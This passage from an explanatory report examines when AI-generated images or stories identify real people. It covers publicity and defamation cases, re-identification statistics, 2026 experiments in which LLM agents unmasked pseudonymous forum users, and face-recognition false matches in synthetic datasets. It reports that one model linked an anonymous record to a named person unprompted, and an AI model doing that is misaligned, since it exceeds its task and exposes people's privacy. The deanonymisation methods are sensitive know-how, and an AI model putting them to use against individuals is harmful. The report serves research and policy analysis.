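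The majority explained this with an imaginary advertisement aimed at basketball fans, in which a bald, dark-skinned robot in a red uniform with the number 23 dunks a ball with its tongue hanging out. Each detail means little alone, but together they would make any fan think of Michael Jordan. By the same reasoning, many women are blonde and wear gowns, but only White did so while turning letters on that set. The defendants had called their own commercial the "Vanna White" ad. The court reasoned that if the law covered only a fixed list of ways to use someone's identity, advertisers would find another.

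Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting when the court refused to rehear the case, argued that the majority had given famous people a right over anything that reminds viewers of them. He pointed out that nobody would think of White if the letter board were missing, and that almost any figure standing beside it would bring her to mind. On this view, White had gained control over a role in a game show that other people owned.

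Kozinski's objection is persuasive for pictures in general. People constantly remind one another of celebrities, and an artist who wanted to joke about game shows could hardly avoid evoking White. The majority answered that it was dealing only with advertising, which profits from making viewers think of the celebrity, and that free speech protections would defeat most claims over parody and other expression. That limit is reasonable for a court, which sees the finished advertisement, but an image generator often has no information about whether the user will put the picture in an advertisement, a cartoon or a family chat. If developers blocked everything that evoked a famous person, they would apply the rule far beyond the cases the court designed it for.

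Details can also identify people who are much less famous than White. In the college-athlete litigation over Electronic Arts' football games, which the Ninth Circuit considered in 2013, a virtual quarterback had no name but shared the former player Sam Keller's team, number, height, weight, home state and style of play. The court rejected, at an early stage, the company's defence that its games were protected creative works, because the games realistically showed players doing what had made them known. This case is closer to output C than the Samsung robot case is, because a combination of ordinary facts identified Keller.

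A current lawsuit combines several of these arguments. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reports that the basketball player accuses the makers of the app "Bron" of violating his publicity rights and trademarks through its name and generated images of him. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), the complaint describes a figure with James's tattoos and voice in a locker room, wearing his number 23 jersey with "Bron" on it and scrolling through the app, which helps users research bets.

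The complaint also alleges that the advertisement falsely suggests that James bets on NBA games, which the league's rules forbid. The makers removed it from their own accounts after a letter from his lawyers. No court has ruled on these claims. His lawyers' description of the figure resembles the reasoning in *White*, but James has much stronger evidence. This figure is meant to look like a man and has his voice, tattoos and nickname, so he would not need the broad rule that Kozinski criticised.

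### What the newer statutes require

Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "deep fake" as a generated or manipulated image, recording or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Article 50(4) requires those who use AI systems to make such content to disclose that it is artificial. The duty does not apply to purely personal, non-professional use and is lighter for evidently creative or satirical works.

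The definition does not require anyone to recognise a particular person. The imagined viewer only has to think the content authentic, and the maker's intention is irrelevant. Read literally, the definition could cover almost every realistic portrait, since any believable face resembles somebody who exists. The Act's explanatory notes narrow this slightly by referring to content that "appreciably resembles" existing persons. A broad reading would do limited harm because the content would only have to be labelled.

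The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images online without the consent of the person they show. To be an "identifiable individual" under the Act, the person must appear in the image in whole or in part, and the image must display their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark. A "digital forgery" is an intimate depiction of such a person, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic depiction of them.

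Prosecutors must show that the publisher acted knowingly and, if the depicted person is an adult, that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The Act separately requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. In practice, the depicted person has to recognise herself, since she must find the image and tell the platform that it shows her.

The Act is less clear about what the "reasonable person" needs to know. Suppose someone generates a nude from a woman's name and posts it with her name attached, but the face the model invented is not hers. A stranger might take it for a real picture of her, while her friends would see that it is someone else. The Act does not specify whether the reasonable person has ever seen her. It also requires her to appear in the image, so a prosecutor would struggle if the name were the only connection. The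 post would be easier to deal with under English defamation law, because the name identifies her and readers who have never met her may believe the picture is real.

California's *Civil Code section 3344* treats a person as "readily identifiable" from a photograph if someone looking at it with the naked eye can reasonably determine that the person in it is the one complaining. A look-alike should therefore not satisfy the test. The section applies only when someone "knowingly" uses a likeness on products or in advertising. Since a 2025 amendment, anyone whom a court orders to remove a likeness normally has two business days to do so.

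The naked-eye test is of limited use for generated images because the section uses it only to define "photograph". A newly generated picture of a living person fits better under "likeness", which the section does not define. California's separate statute on dead celebrities is more explicit. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to state laws, that statute changed in 2025 to address digital replicas, which it defines as highly realistic computer-generated representations that are readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects living people's voices in similar terms and expressly includes simulations, which avoids the problem Midler had with California's statute on living people.

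The table compares the main tests. Where a test does not settle a point, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Test | Who has to recognise the person? | Does intent count? | Is resemblance alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English libel: name or description | Reasonable readers, including acquaintances with special knowledge | No | A coincidental match can be, if readers would think the work is about the claimant |
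| English libel: photograph of a look-alike | The same readers | Yes, deliberate use may be malicious falsehood | No |
| American libel | Readers who reasonably think the writer meant the claimant | The publisher must usually be at least negligent | No |
| California's judge-made right of publicity | The advertisement's audience | Deliberate imitation was essential in *Midler* and useful evidence in *White* | Sometimes, if an advertiser exploits it |
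| California's section 3344 | A viewer using the naked eye, for photographs | Yes, the use must be knowing | No |
| EU AI Act: "deep fake" | Nobody in particular, but the content must seem authentic to a person | No | Possibly, if the content also seems authentic |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: "digital forgery" | A reasonable person judges whether it looks authentic | Yes, publication must be knowing | Probably not, since the person must appear in the image |

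### Outputs A and C under these tests

The portrait of the accountant, output A, makes no damaging claim about anyone. Suppose a website uses it to illustrate an article about embezzlement, and a real accountant's clients think they recognise him. The *O'Shea* ruling would probably defeat his claim in England. Morland's argument about journalism fits this case less well, because a newspaper covering a riot needs pictures of the people who were there, whereas the website could have used a picture with no person in it. But the website has no better way of finding people who resemble the portrait than the *Sunday Mirror* had of finding people who resembled Miss E.

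The answer could change if the model had reproduced a real man's face from a training photograph. Morland's exception was for people who resemble someone else's photograph, and this man would be the source of the picture. The older rule, under which the publisher's innocence is no defence, might then apply. That would be an odd result, because the website could not tell from the picture whether the man was its source or a coincidental double. No English court appears to have decided the point.

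In the United States, the website's lack of fault would be a strong defence to a libel claim. A claim under section 3344 would fail too, unless the website had used the picture to sell something and knew whose face it was. The EU's labelling duty might still apply, because it doesn't depend on fault or recognition. If the user posts the portrait under her neighbour's name, the quality of the likeness hardly matters for defamation, because readers will think the post is about him.

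Defamation law matters much more for Output C, the story with no name, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only visual depictions and the AI Act's definition of a deep fake does not include text. Suppose the story makes its bookkeeper a thief, the user based him on her former employer, and she shares the story with people in the town. English judges would consider whether people who know the employer would recognise him, and changing or omitting his name would not protect her. An American court would look for a close match, as in *Bindrim*, and would probably find one if she had supplied his town, job and past. She would still have a defence if he really had stolen.

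If she invented everything and a local man happens to match, English and American law would probably treat her differently. In England she could be liable even if she had never heard of him, provided that readers would take the story for fact. Since the Defamation Act 2013, he would also have to prove that it caused him serious harm. She could offer a correction, an apology and compensation under an earlier Act, but Morland noted that this is not a complete defence. In America the man would usually have to show that she was careless, and *Clare v. Farrell* suggests that an accidental match in an obvious work of fiction is not enough.

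How the story is presented therefore matters as much as its details. A short story that opens with an impossible event can include the same town, job and past as a post that begins "you won't believe what our bookkeeper did", but only the post gives readers a reason to look for a real man. A model writing output C can consider this and whether the user supplied the details as facts about someone she knows.

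## Identifying people from details without a name: the 2026 deanonymisation experiments

In the defamation cases, the people who recognised the claimant mostly knew him already. A stranger can also identify someone from a description that doesn't name them, by combining facts that are each true of many people. Researchers call this deanonymisation or re-identification. For decades it took expertise and much manual work, but in 2026 several teams showed that language models can do much of it cheaply.

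### How ordinary facts combine

Suppose output C is about a bookkeeper in a particular town who used to work at sea, and the country has 50 million adults. With some made-up but plausible shares, the number of people who fit falls quickly:

| Detail | Share of adults | Adults who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Works as a bookkeeper | 1 in 200 | 100 |
| Once worked at sea | 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 |

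The last figure is an average, meaning that about one in twenty equally rare descriptions written at random would fit somebody. So if the details come from a real man, he is probably the only person they fit.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give formulas for this. If *p* is the chance that a random person fits the description and *n* is the size of the population, then

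chance that nobody else fits = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

chance that a match is the right person = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (n · p)

The second figure is higher because someone choosing among several matching people may still pick the right one. For the bookkeeper, *p* is one in a billion, and the formulas give about 95% and 98%.

However, multiplying the shares only works if the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the chance of another. Towns, jobs and pasts rarely are. If the town is a port where 1 in 50 adults has worked at sea, an average of two of its hundred bookkeepers will fit, not 0.05. The chance that our man is the only one who fits falls to about 14%, and the chance that a match is the right person falls to 43%. If sailors hardly ever become bookkeepers, the combination is instead even rarer than the table suggests.

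In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction because a Los Angeles prosecutor had misused probability. Witnesses had described a couple with several distinctive features. The prosecutor guessed how common each feature was, multiplied his guesses, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. He had no evidence for his guesses, and some of the features overlapped, since many men with beards also have moustaches. The court also calculated that even if the one-in-12-million figure were right, an area with close to 12 million couples would have about a 41% chance of containing a second couple who fitted the description.

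### Postcodes, films and phone records

The best-known early results come from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) considered a list of 54,805 voters in five ZIP codes (American postcodes). Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, so many voters were likely to be the only person with theirs. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, sex, ZIP code and date of birth probably singled out 87% of the US population. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP code count with the 2000 census and got 63%.

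Sweeney had also used these three facts to find the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous hospital data. Critics replied that the record might have belonged to another man with the same birth date and ZIP code. Rocher and colleagues tested this objection with a statistical model that allows for links between facts, and estimated a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. If the record had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

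Tastes and movements can identify people too. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published the ratings of about 480,000 subscribers without their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) found that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with more accurate dates were enough for 68%. Their method gave more weight to films that few people had rated, because those films distinguish a subscriber better. MIT Media Lab's *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility* summarises a similar result by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who studied 15 months of location data from 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to identify 95% of them.

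All of these studies used tables of dates, ratings or locations. A story or forum post has no columns to compare, so until recently a person had to read it and follow up the clues by hand.

### The experiments of February 2026

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Nobody can confirm a guess about a truly anonymous account without exposing its owner, so they mostly used people who were not anonymous. For example, they found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to work out who each person was. They did not publish the agent or its instructions, to avoid enabling misuse.

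The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. In most other cases it gave no answer. The team ran the same kind of test on two small groups of Reddit users, and on 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed:

| Group | People | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
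| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users in a careers forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

Of the people in the table, only the scientists were really anonymous. The researchers judged those matches by hand and say they cannot fully verify them. Recall was low in the careers forum, probably because many users discussed software jobs without mentioning an employer or a project.

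A larger experiment started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The researchers set the system's confidence threshold so that 99% of its answers would be correct. At that threshold, a method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1% of the people, and the language models found 45.1%. Without a step in which a model reasoned about a shortlist of candidates, the language models found 4.4%.

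More detail also made users much easier to match. In a test using only film discussions on Reddit, the researchers divided each user's posts between two sets of forums and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles were probably easier to identify than typical ones. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has little reason to be careful, and may leave more clues than someone who wants to stay hidden. The 67% is therefore probably too high for pseudonymous accounts in general. The scientists were also easier to identify, because the team chose those who had talked about their past research. Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the same collection for *AgentDoxx*, mostly with a smaller model,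 and their repeated searches consistently matched only 43 people.

Precision also depends on how often there is anybody to find. Let π be the share of searches for which the right person is among the candidates. Of those searches, a share *T* finds the right person and a share *W* returns the wrong one. When the right person is not among the candidates, a share *G* of searches returns someone anyway. Then

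precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)G)

If *T* is 45% and *W* and *G* are both 1%, precision is 98% when every search has a right answer, 82% when one in ten does, and 31% when one in a hundred does. Every search in the LinkedIn experiment had a right answer, so a larger share of the same system's answers would be wrong on a random collection of accounts. The system could compensate by answering less often. In another Reddit test, the researchers estimated that a system could keep its precision at 90% even if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, but it would then find only about 9% of the people who could be found.

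In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix test with groups of 1,000 subscribers. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. In a separate set of invented cases, Claude 4.5 connected an anonymous record to a named person in 16 of 20 cases, even though it had not been asked to identify anyone. A model that edits or summarises output C might also work out whom it describes without being asked.

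### Stories about real people

Wen and Li's main experiment is the closest to output C, because a language model wrote the text. They collected facts about 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages. A model then wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. Each interview included some of the facts but described employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed any remaining names of people.

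The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Three models with public weights identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. All the subjects had publicised their own lives, so these figures are not estimates for the general population.

Disguising the interviews gave only partial protection. Wen and Li tried several methods on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one system had identified. After software masked the names of places, organisations and so on, at least one system could still identify 85% of the subjects from ordinary wording, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a length of time. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced the average identification rate from 75% to 34%. Even then, several models' answers attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and named the right person.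 A user who changes her former employer's town and age may still leave him identifiable.

On average, the systems confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are easy to find online and together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. A small-town bookkeeper probably leaves few traces online and so may be as hard to identify as the actors.

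These results affect what counts as a "reasonably likely" means of identification under European law, since that depends partly on cost. Each search by Lermen and colleagues' agent cost between $1 and $4, and they estimate the same work could take a human investigator hours. Newer models are also more capable. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, a small model from April 2025 with web search identified 42% of the subjects, and a model from July 2026 identified 95%. A developer who decided in early 2025 that nobody could trace the people in a set of stories would have to check again. Even an inexpensive search can identify someone only if there is public information about them to find.

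### Could the match be a coincidence?

A user whose story fits a real bookkeeper may say that she invented the character and the match is a coincidence. Critics made a similar argument about Weld's medical record, but hers is stronger because a fictional character may not correspond to anyone, while a medical record always belongs to a real patient.

The plausibility of her explanation depends on how rare the combination of details is. If 1,000 stories have details as rare as those in the table, and 100 are about real people and 900 are invented, then all 100 true stories will match someone, and so will about 44 (5%) of the invented ones, by accident. A story that matches a real person then has roughly a 70% chance of being about a real person. If the stories are set in the port, where two bookkeepers fit on average, about 780 of the invented ones will match somebody, so a match is almost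 no evidence of where the character came from.

If a chatbot invents a million characters with details as rare as those in the table, about 50,000 of them will fit a real person. The number could well be higher, because writers choose details that belong together rather than picking them at random. Developers can therefore expect many accidental matches, and a match alone is weak evidence against a user who asked for fiction.

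The most telling details are rare and unrelated to each other. A bookkeeper who is careful, wears glasses and worries about money is a stock character, and each of those traits makes the others more likely. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation when a character and a real man both have five children, left the merchant navy in the same year and spent eleven years restoring the same chapel. Details the plot does not need are especially suspicious, since an author has no obvious reason to invent them.

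Differences between the character and the real person count in the user's favour, but sometimes only slightly, because people who write about someone they know often change a few facts. Counting every similarity while dismissing every difference as a disguise would be unfair, because almost any character could then be said to match somebody. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of the eleven scientists their agent named because the interviews contradicted what was known about them. Someone comparing output C with a real man should likewise reject the match if the output contradicts what is known about him, unless there is separate evidence that the user was writing about him.

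The match could also come from the model's training, and the user may not know this. Some models can name a person from a description without searching, so they must have learned facts about that person's life in training. A model asked to invent a bookkeeper could presumably reuse such facts without the name. The match would then not be a coincidence, even though the user truthfully said she had nobody in mind.

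## Matching synthetic faces to real people: the false matches of 2026

Anyone who wonders whether the accountant in output A is a real man can run the portrait through a face recogniser, but a large enough gallery will almost certainly produce a match even if he is invented. Invented faces often pass for a real person's by accident, just as invented characters often fit a real person's life. In 2026, researchers found that recognisers matched nearly every picture in some synthetic collections to people whose photographs the generator had never used.

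### How many strangers match by chance

A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million sounds almost perfect. According to Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, Apple claims about this rate for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. But if software compared one face with all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of false matches would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Even if the portrait did show a living man, the list would include him and about 8,000 other people. The false match rate would have to be about one in 800 billion for the expected number of false matches to fall to 0.01.

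Much smaller galleries have the same problem if the threshold is looser. CASIA-WebFace, a collection that researchers use to train recognisers, contains photographs of 10,572 people. At an FMR of 0.1%, a face compared once with each of them has about 10.6 expected false matches. Grother, who tests recognisers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual formula for a gallery of *N* people:

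chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

For CASIA-WebFace this comes to 99.997%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every comparison. Grother warns that some search algorithms do not follow it, because their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

Chance matches are much less of a problem in a small gallery. Grother gives the example of a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats at an FMR of one in a million. About one innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, or five on a day with 10,000 visitors. A company that checks generated portraits against a few hundred people who have consented to the use of their faces could expect similarly few false matches. But the company could not tell from that check whether the accountant is one of the billions of people outside the gallery.

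### Early searches for real people in synthetic datasets

Most of the evidence on generated faces comes from researchers who want to train face recognition systems without using real people. Their field developed using photographs collected from the web without consent, and the creators of several large collections have since withdrawn them. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) counted 25 synthetic datasets meant to replace such collections. A synthetic dataset protects nobody if its faces belong to the people in the generator's training photographs, a failure researchers call identity leakage.

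In *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021) looked for identities leaking from the training data of StyleGAN2, a generator trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator in which one neural network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The researchers paired real faces with generated ones and with other real faces, then compared how similar the faces were in each kind of pair. If identities had leaked, real and generated faces should have been more similar on average than two real faces.

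They were closer according to two of the five recognisers. Two others showed a small difference in the opposite direction, and the fifth, the most accurate on a separate set of photographs, showed no difference. Tinsley and colleagues had expected the better recognisers to detect leakage consistently, but the two that found it ranked second and fourth for accuracy. The study's design also could not distinguish leakage from an effect of the generator's settings. The generator was set to trade some variety for quality, which keeps its faces nearer the average, and an average face may well be a little closer to everyone.

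A better test compares people who were in the training data with people who were not. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, trained their own GANs so that they knew whose photographs each one was trained on. They then built a recogniser from other photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in the GAN's training set, and used it to match each of about 17,000 generated faces to the most likely person. If the matches were random, each person would be matched about twice. The stricter version of their test flagged anyone matched more than 20 times.

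When the GAN was trained on 111 people, 69.5% of the people the test flagged had been in the training data, compared with 1.3% for random guessing. The test found 36.9% of the people in the training data. When the GAN was trained on 880 people, 14.3% of those flagged had been in the training data, not much better than the 10.2% from guessing, and the test found 0.3% of the people in the training data.

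However, including many people in the training data did not protect those who appeared too often. In another experiment, Webster and colleagues trained a GAN on about 300 pictures of each of 80 people and only 20 pictures of each of 2,000 others. The test picked out members of the overrepresented group with 56.2% precision, compared with 0.9% for guessing. This is good evidence of origin because it relies on the same name coming up repeatedly over thousands of pictures. The test requires a list of suspects and a generator that the tester can run thousands of times, so it could not be run on a single portrait.

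*Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared every image in six finished synthetic datasets with every photograph in the training set of the generator that produced it. At a threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.01% on a standard benchmark, almost every synthetic image matched someone in the training set, which, taken at face value, would mean that almost none of the synthetic faces were new people.

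Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel looked at up to 1,500 of the closest pairs for each dataset and found some convincing cases, in which several observers agreed that the two pictures showed the same person. They rejected many other pairs. Some showed young children, whom both people and software find hard to tell apart. In others, the synthetic image did not contain a face, or the two people looked different. They concluded that similarity scores alone could not measure leakage and called for a better method.

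They had also compared each dataset only with photographs its generator had used. Without a comparison against photographs it had not used, nobody could tell how many matches would have turned up anyway.

### Matches with people the generator never saw

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* made this comparison in October 2026. It came from largely the same team as the survey *Beyond Real Faces* and covers nine synthetic datasets, with between 149,000 and about a million images each, and four collections of real photographs. The researchers knew which collections had been used to build each generator. They also recorded which ones had shaped its identities in another way, since many generators take as input a face embedding that determines whose face they draw.

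The researchers used five face recognisers and set each one's threshold so that 0.1% of pairs of different people from a standard set of real photographs would falsely match. For every synthetic image, they found the most similar real photograph in a collection and checked whether the similarity score passed the threshold. Earlier studies had measured leakage this way.

At least 99.9% of the images in each of the nine datasets matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace, although five of the generators had no connection with that collection. The result was the same for WebFace4M, which has about 206,000 people. The researchers call such matches phantom leakage. Collections gathered from the web often include the same people, so a generator could reproduce someone in CASIA-WebFace after seeing them elsewhere. This overlap may explain some of the matches but hardly all of them. SynFace, one of those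 five datasets, has a million images, but its generator learned only from the 70,000 Flickr photographs.

The results for CelebA, a collection with 10,177 people, depended almost entirely on the recogniser:

| Synthetic dataset | Did its generator use CelebA? | Matched by IResNet18 | Matched by TransFace | Matched by EdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperFace | Yes | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% |
| Digi2Real | Yes | 0.7% | 86.4% | 98.3% |
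| SynFace | No | 0.5% | 87.2% | 99.1% |
| SFace2 | No | 0.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% |

All three recognisers matched a larger share of SFace2's images than of HyperFace's, even though only HyperFace's generator had trained on CelebA. So one cannot tell from these match rates which generator trained on CelebA.

The formula for chance matches also fails to account for the spread in the HyperFace results. With 10,177 people and an FMR of 0.1%, it predicts that more than 99.99% of the faces will match someone, whichever recogniser is used. EdgeFace came close to that rate, but IResNet18 found a match for only about one face in 300. Leakage cannot explain the low figure, since it would have increased the number of matches.

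IResNet18's 0.1% error rate was measured on one set of real photographs, and it very likely does not carry over to generated faces and a different collection. If it did, each HyperFace image would have about ten false matches on average. Only 0.3% of the images have any, so each of those would have to match some 3,400 people on average, a third of everyone in CelebA.

The errors are not independent either. A recogniser will match a face to many people or to nobody, depending on whether it places the face in a crowded or an empty part of its range. The size of the gallery also mattered less than the formula implies. CASIA-WebFace has only 4% more people than CelebA, yet IResNet18 matched 0.3% of HyperFace's images to someone in CelebA and all of them to someone in CASIA-WebFace. Differences in cropping, pose or picture quality may be responsible, but the experiment does not settle this.

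### Scaled Overlap: how close is unusually close?

Since strangers resemble one another, the researchers proposed asking whether synthetic faces are closer to real people than real people are to each other. Their measure, Scaled Overlap (SO), starts with two sets of scores. For each real photograph, software finds the most similar photograph of a different person in the same collection. For each synthetic image, it finds the most similar real photograph. The researchers average the scores of all five recognisers, so that one program's mistakes count for less. Then

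SO = 100 ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

Here *f_S(x)* is the distribution of the synthetic images' scores, and *F_R(x)* is the share of the real photographs' scores that are below *x*. The integral runs over all possible scores, from −1 to 1. SO is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image is closer to its nearest real photograph than a randomly chosen real photograph is to the nearest photograph of a different person.

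If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher score, so SO is 50. The integral gives the same result, because *f_R* is the derivative of *F_R*, and integrating *F_R* as it rises from 0 to 1 gives ½. The researchers therefore treat 50 as the point of no leakage and anything higher as a sign that a dataset is too close to real people.

A small made-up example shows how this differs from counting matches. Suppose four real people score 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 with their nearest strangers, and two synthetic datasets contain four faces each:

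| Dataset | Scores with the nearest real person | Share of the real scores below each | SO |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% | 37.5 |
| Y | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 | 50%, 75%, 100%, 100% | 81.25 |

All eight synthetic faces pass EdgeFace's threshold of 0.2316, so the older method would report 100% leakage for both datasets. Under SO, the faces in X are no closer to real people than one would expect of new strangers, while those in Y are suspiciously close.

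The researchers also calculate SO for whole identities. Each synthetic dataset contains many pictures of each invented person, and averaging their embeddings removes much of the effect of pose and lighting. Doing the same for each real person shows whether an invented person as a whole resembles a real one, even if no two pictures look alike. These are some of the results, all for pairs in which the older method reported 100% leakage:

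| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | Did the generator use it? | SO for identities | SO for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 47.6 | 26.8 |
| SynFace | CASIA-WebFace | No | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| HyperFace | CASIA-WebFace | No | 5.1 | 5.3 |

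Only the top three pairs exceeded 50, and in each of them the generator had used the real collection. This is a clear improvement on a method that gave all six pairs the same result.

A score below 50 is much weaker evidence that a dataset is safe. The researchers tested SO by mixing real photographs into 100,000 HyperFace images, and the score rose in proportion:

SO = (1 − p) × SO of the synthetic images + p × SO of the real ones

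where *p* is the share of real photographs. Starting from HyperFace's 5.3 and assuming that the added photographs would score 95, a dataset in which one image in ten was a real photograph would score only about 14. Around half the images would have to be real before it passed 50. A dataset of mostly unusual faces could therefore expose thousands of people and still look safe.

SO scores below 50 are also a poor guide to which photographs a generator used. IDiff-Face scored 47.6 against a collection it had no connection with, while DCFace, a dataset that did use that collection, scored lower against it. The researchers think the limit should be slightly below 50, partly because real collections contain labelling mistakes. If two photographs of one woman are labelled with different names, they appear to show two people with the same face, which makes the synthetic faces look less unusual than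 they are.

### The real photographs in CemiFace

CemiFace had by far the highest score, so the researchers looked at its closest matches. Each of its invented people has 55 pictures, and the researchers found that numbers 51 to 55 were copies of a photograph of a real person from WebFace4M. An earlier dataset had repeated one generated picture of each person five times to shift the average of that person's pictures. CemiFace's makers copied the technique but used real photographs.

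A year earlier, Borsukiewicz and colleagues had listed CemiFace among the best public datasets, because a recogniser trained on it reached 93.22% accuracy on standard benchmarks. Their leakage check used one recogniser and compared every dataset only with CASIA-WebFace, but the copied photographs came from a different collection.

When the researchers removed the five copies, SO for images fell from 53.7 to 49, about the level expected for unrelated people. SO for identities fell only from 93.3 to 89. So the copies explained the excess among single images, but the invented people as a whole still resembled real ones far too closely.

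The likely reason is that CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace but received its identities as embeddings of faces from WebFace4M. CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M and only 44.4 against CASIA-WebFace, so a developer who checked only the training data would have missed the problem. In this respect, the pictures are closer to output D than to output A, because the generator worked from a particular person's face each time.

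Text-to-image models can reproduce training photographs too, as the T-shirt prompt showed, but nobody had handed the model that face as an input.

### Who gets falsely matched

A portrait's closest matches tend to be people of the same sex and of similar age and ancestry, and face recognition systems make many more mistakes among such people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises the institute's tests, attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy and notes that they occur even in pristine photographs, so better picture quality will not eliminate them.

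How often they occur depends on the group. Grother gives results for one algorithm at a single threshold, which produces an FMR of about one in 33,000 overall. These are the rates when it compared men aged 20 to 35 with others born in the same country, along with the number of false matches one would expect in a gallery of 100,000 such men:

| Country of birth | FMR | Expected false matches per 100,000 |
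|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 4 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 27 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 63 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 65 |

If a company blocked every generated portrait that matched someone in such a gallery, it would block faces like the Ghanaian men's far more often than faces like the Polish men's. NIST's tests have also found higher false match rates for women than for men, and for the very young and the old, although the differences vary widely between algorithms. One possible cause is that the algorithm's training data had too few photographs of a group. The tests use photographs of real people, so the rates for generated faces could differ.

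The make-up of the gallery adds to the effect. In another of Grother's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, with an FMR of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with an FMR of one in 10 million. The example assumes that nobody matches anyone from the other group. Searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, produces about 200 false alarms for the first group and 8 for the second. An average over both groups would hide almost all of this difference.

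Face recognisers have even more trouble telling close relatives apart. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested recognisers on 698 pairs of twins at a threshold that gave a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 for people of the same sex who were not twins. Five of the most accurate algorithms falsely matched more than 99% of comparisons between identical twins and 78% to 85% of comparisons between fraternal twins of the same sex. Raising the threshold enough to separate the twins would have made the algorithms reject too many true matches to be useful. Algorithms that had become more accurate on ordinary photographs were no better at telling twins apart.

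Even a perfect likeness can be matched to the wrong person. If a model reproduces the face of a man with an identical twin, face recognition software will almost always match the image to both brothers. Grother estimates that 0.7% of Americans are identical twins and another 2.4% are fraternal twins. In a June 2026 talk, he still listed twins as a weakness of the technology.

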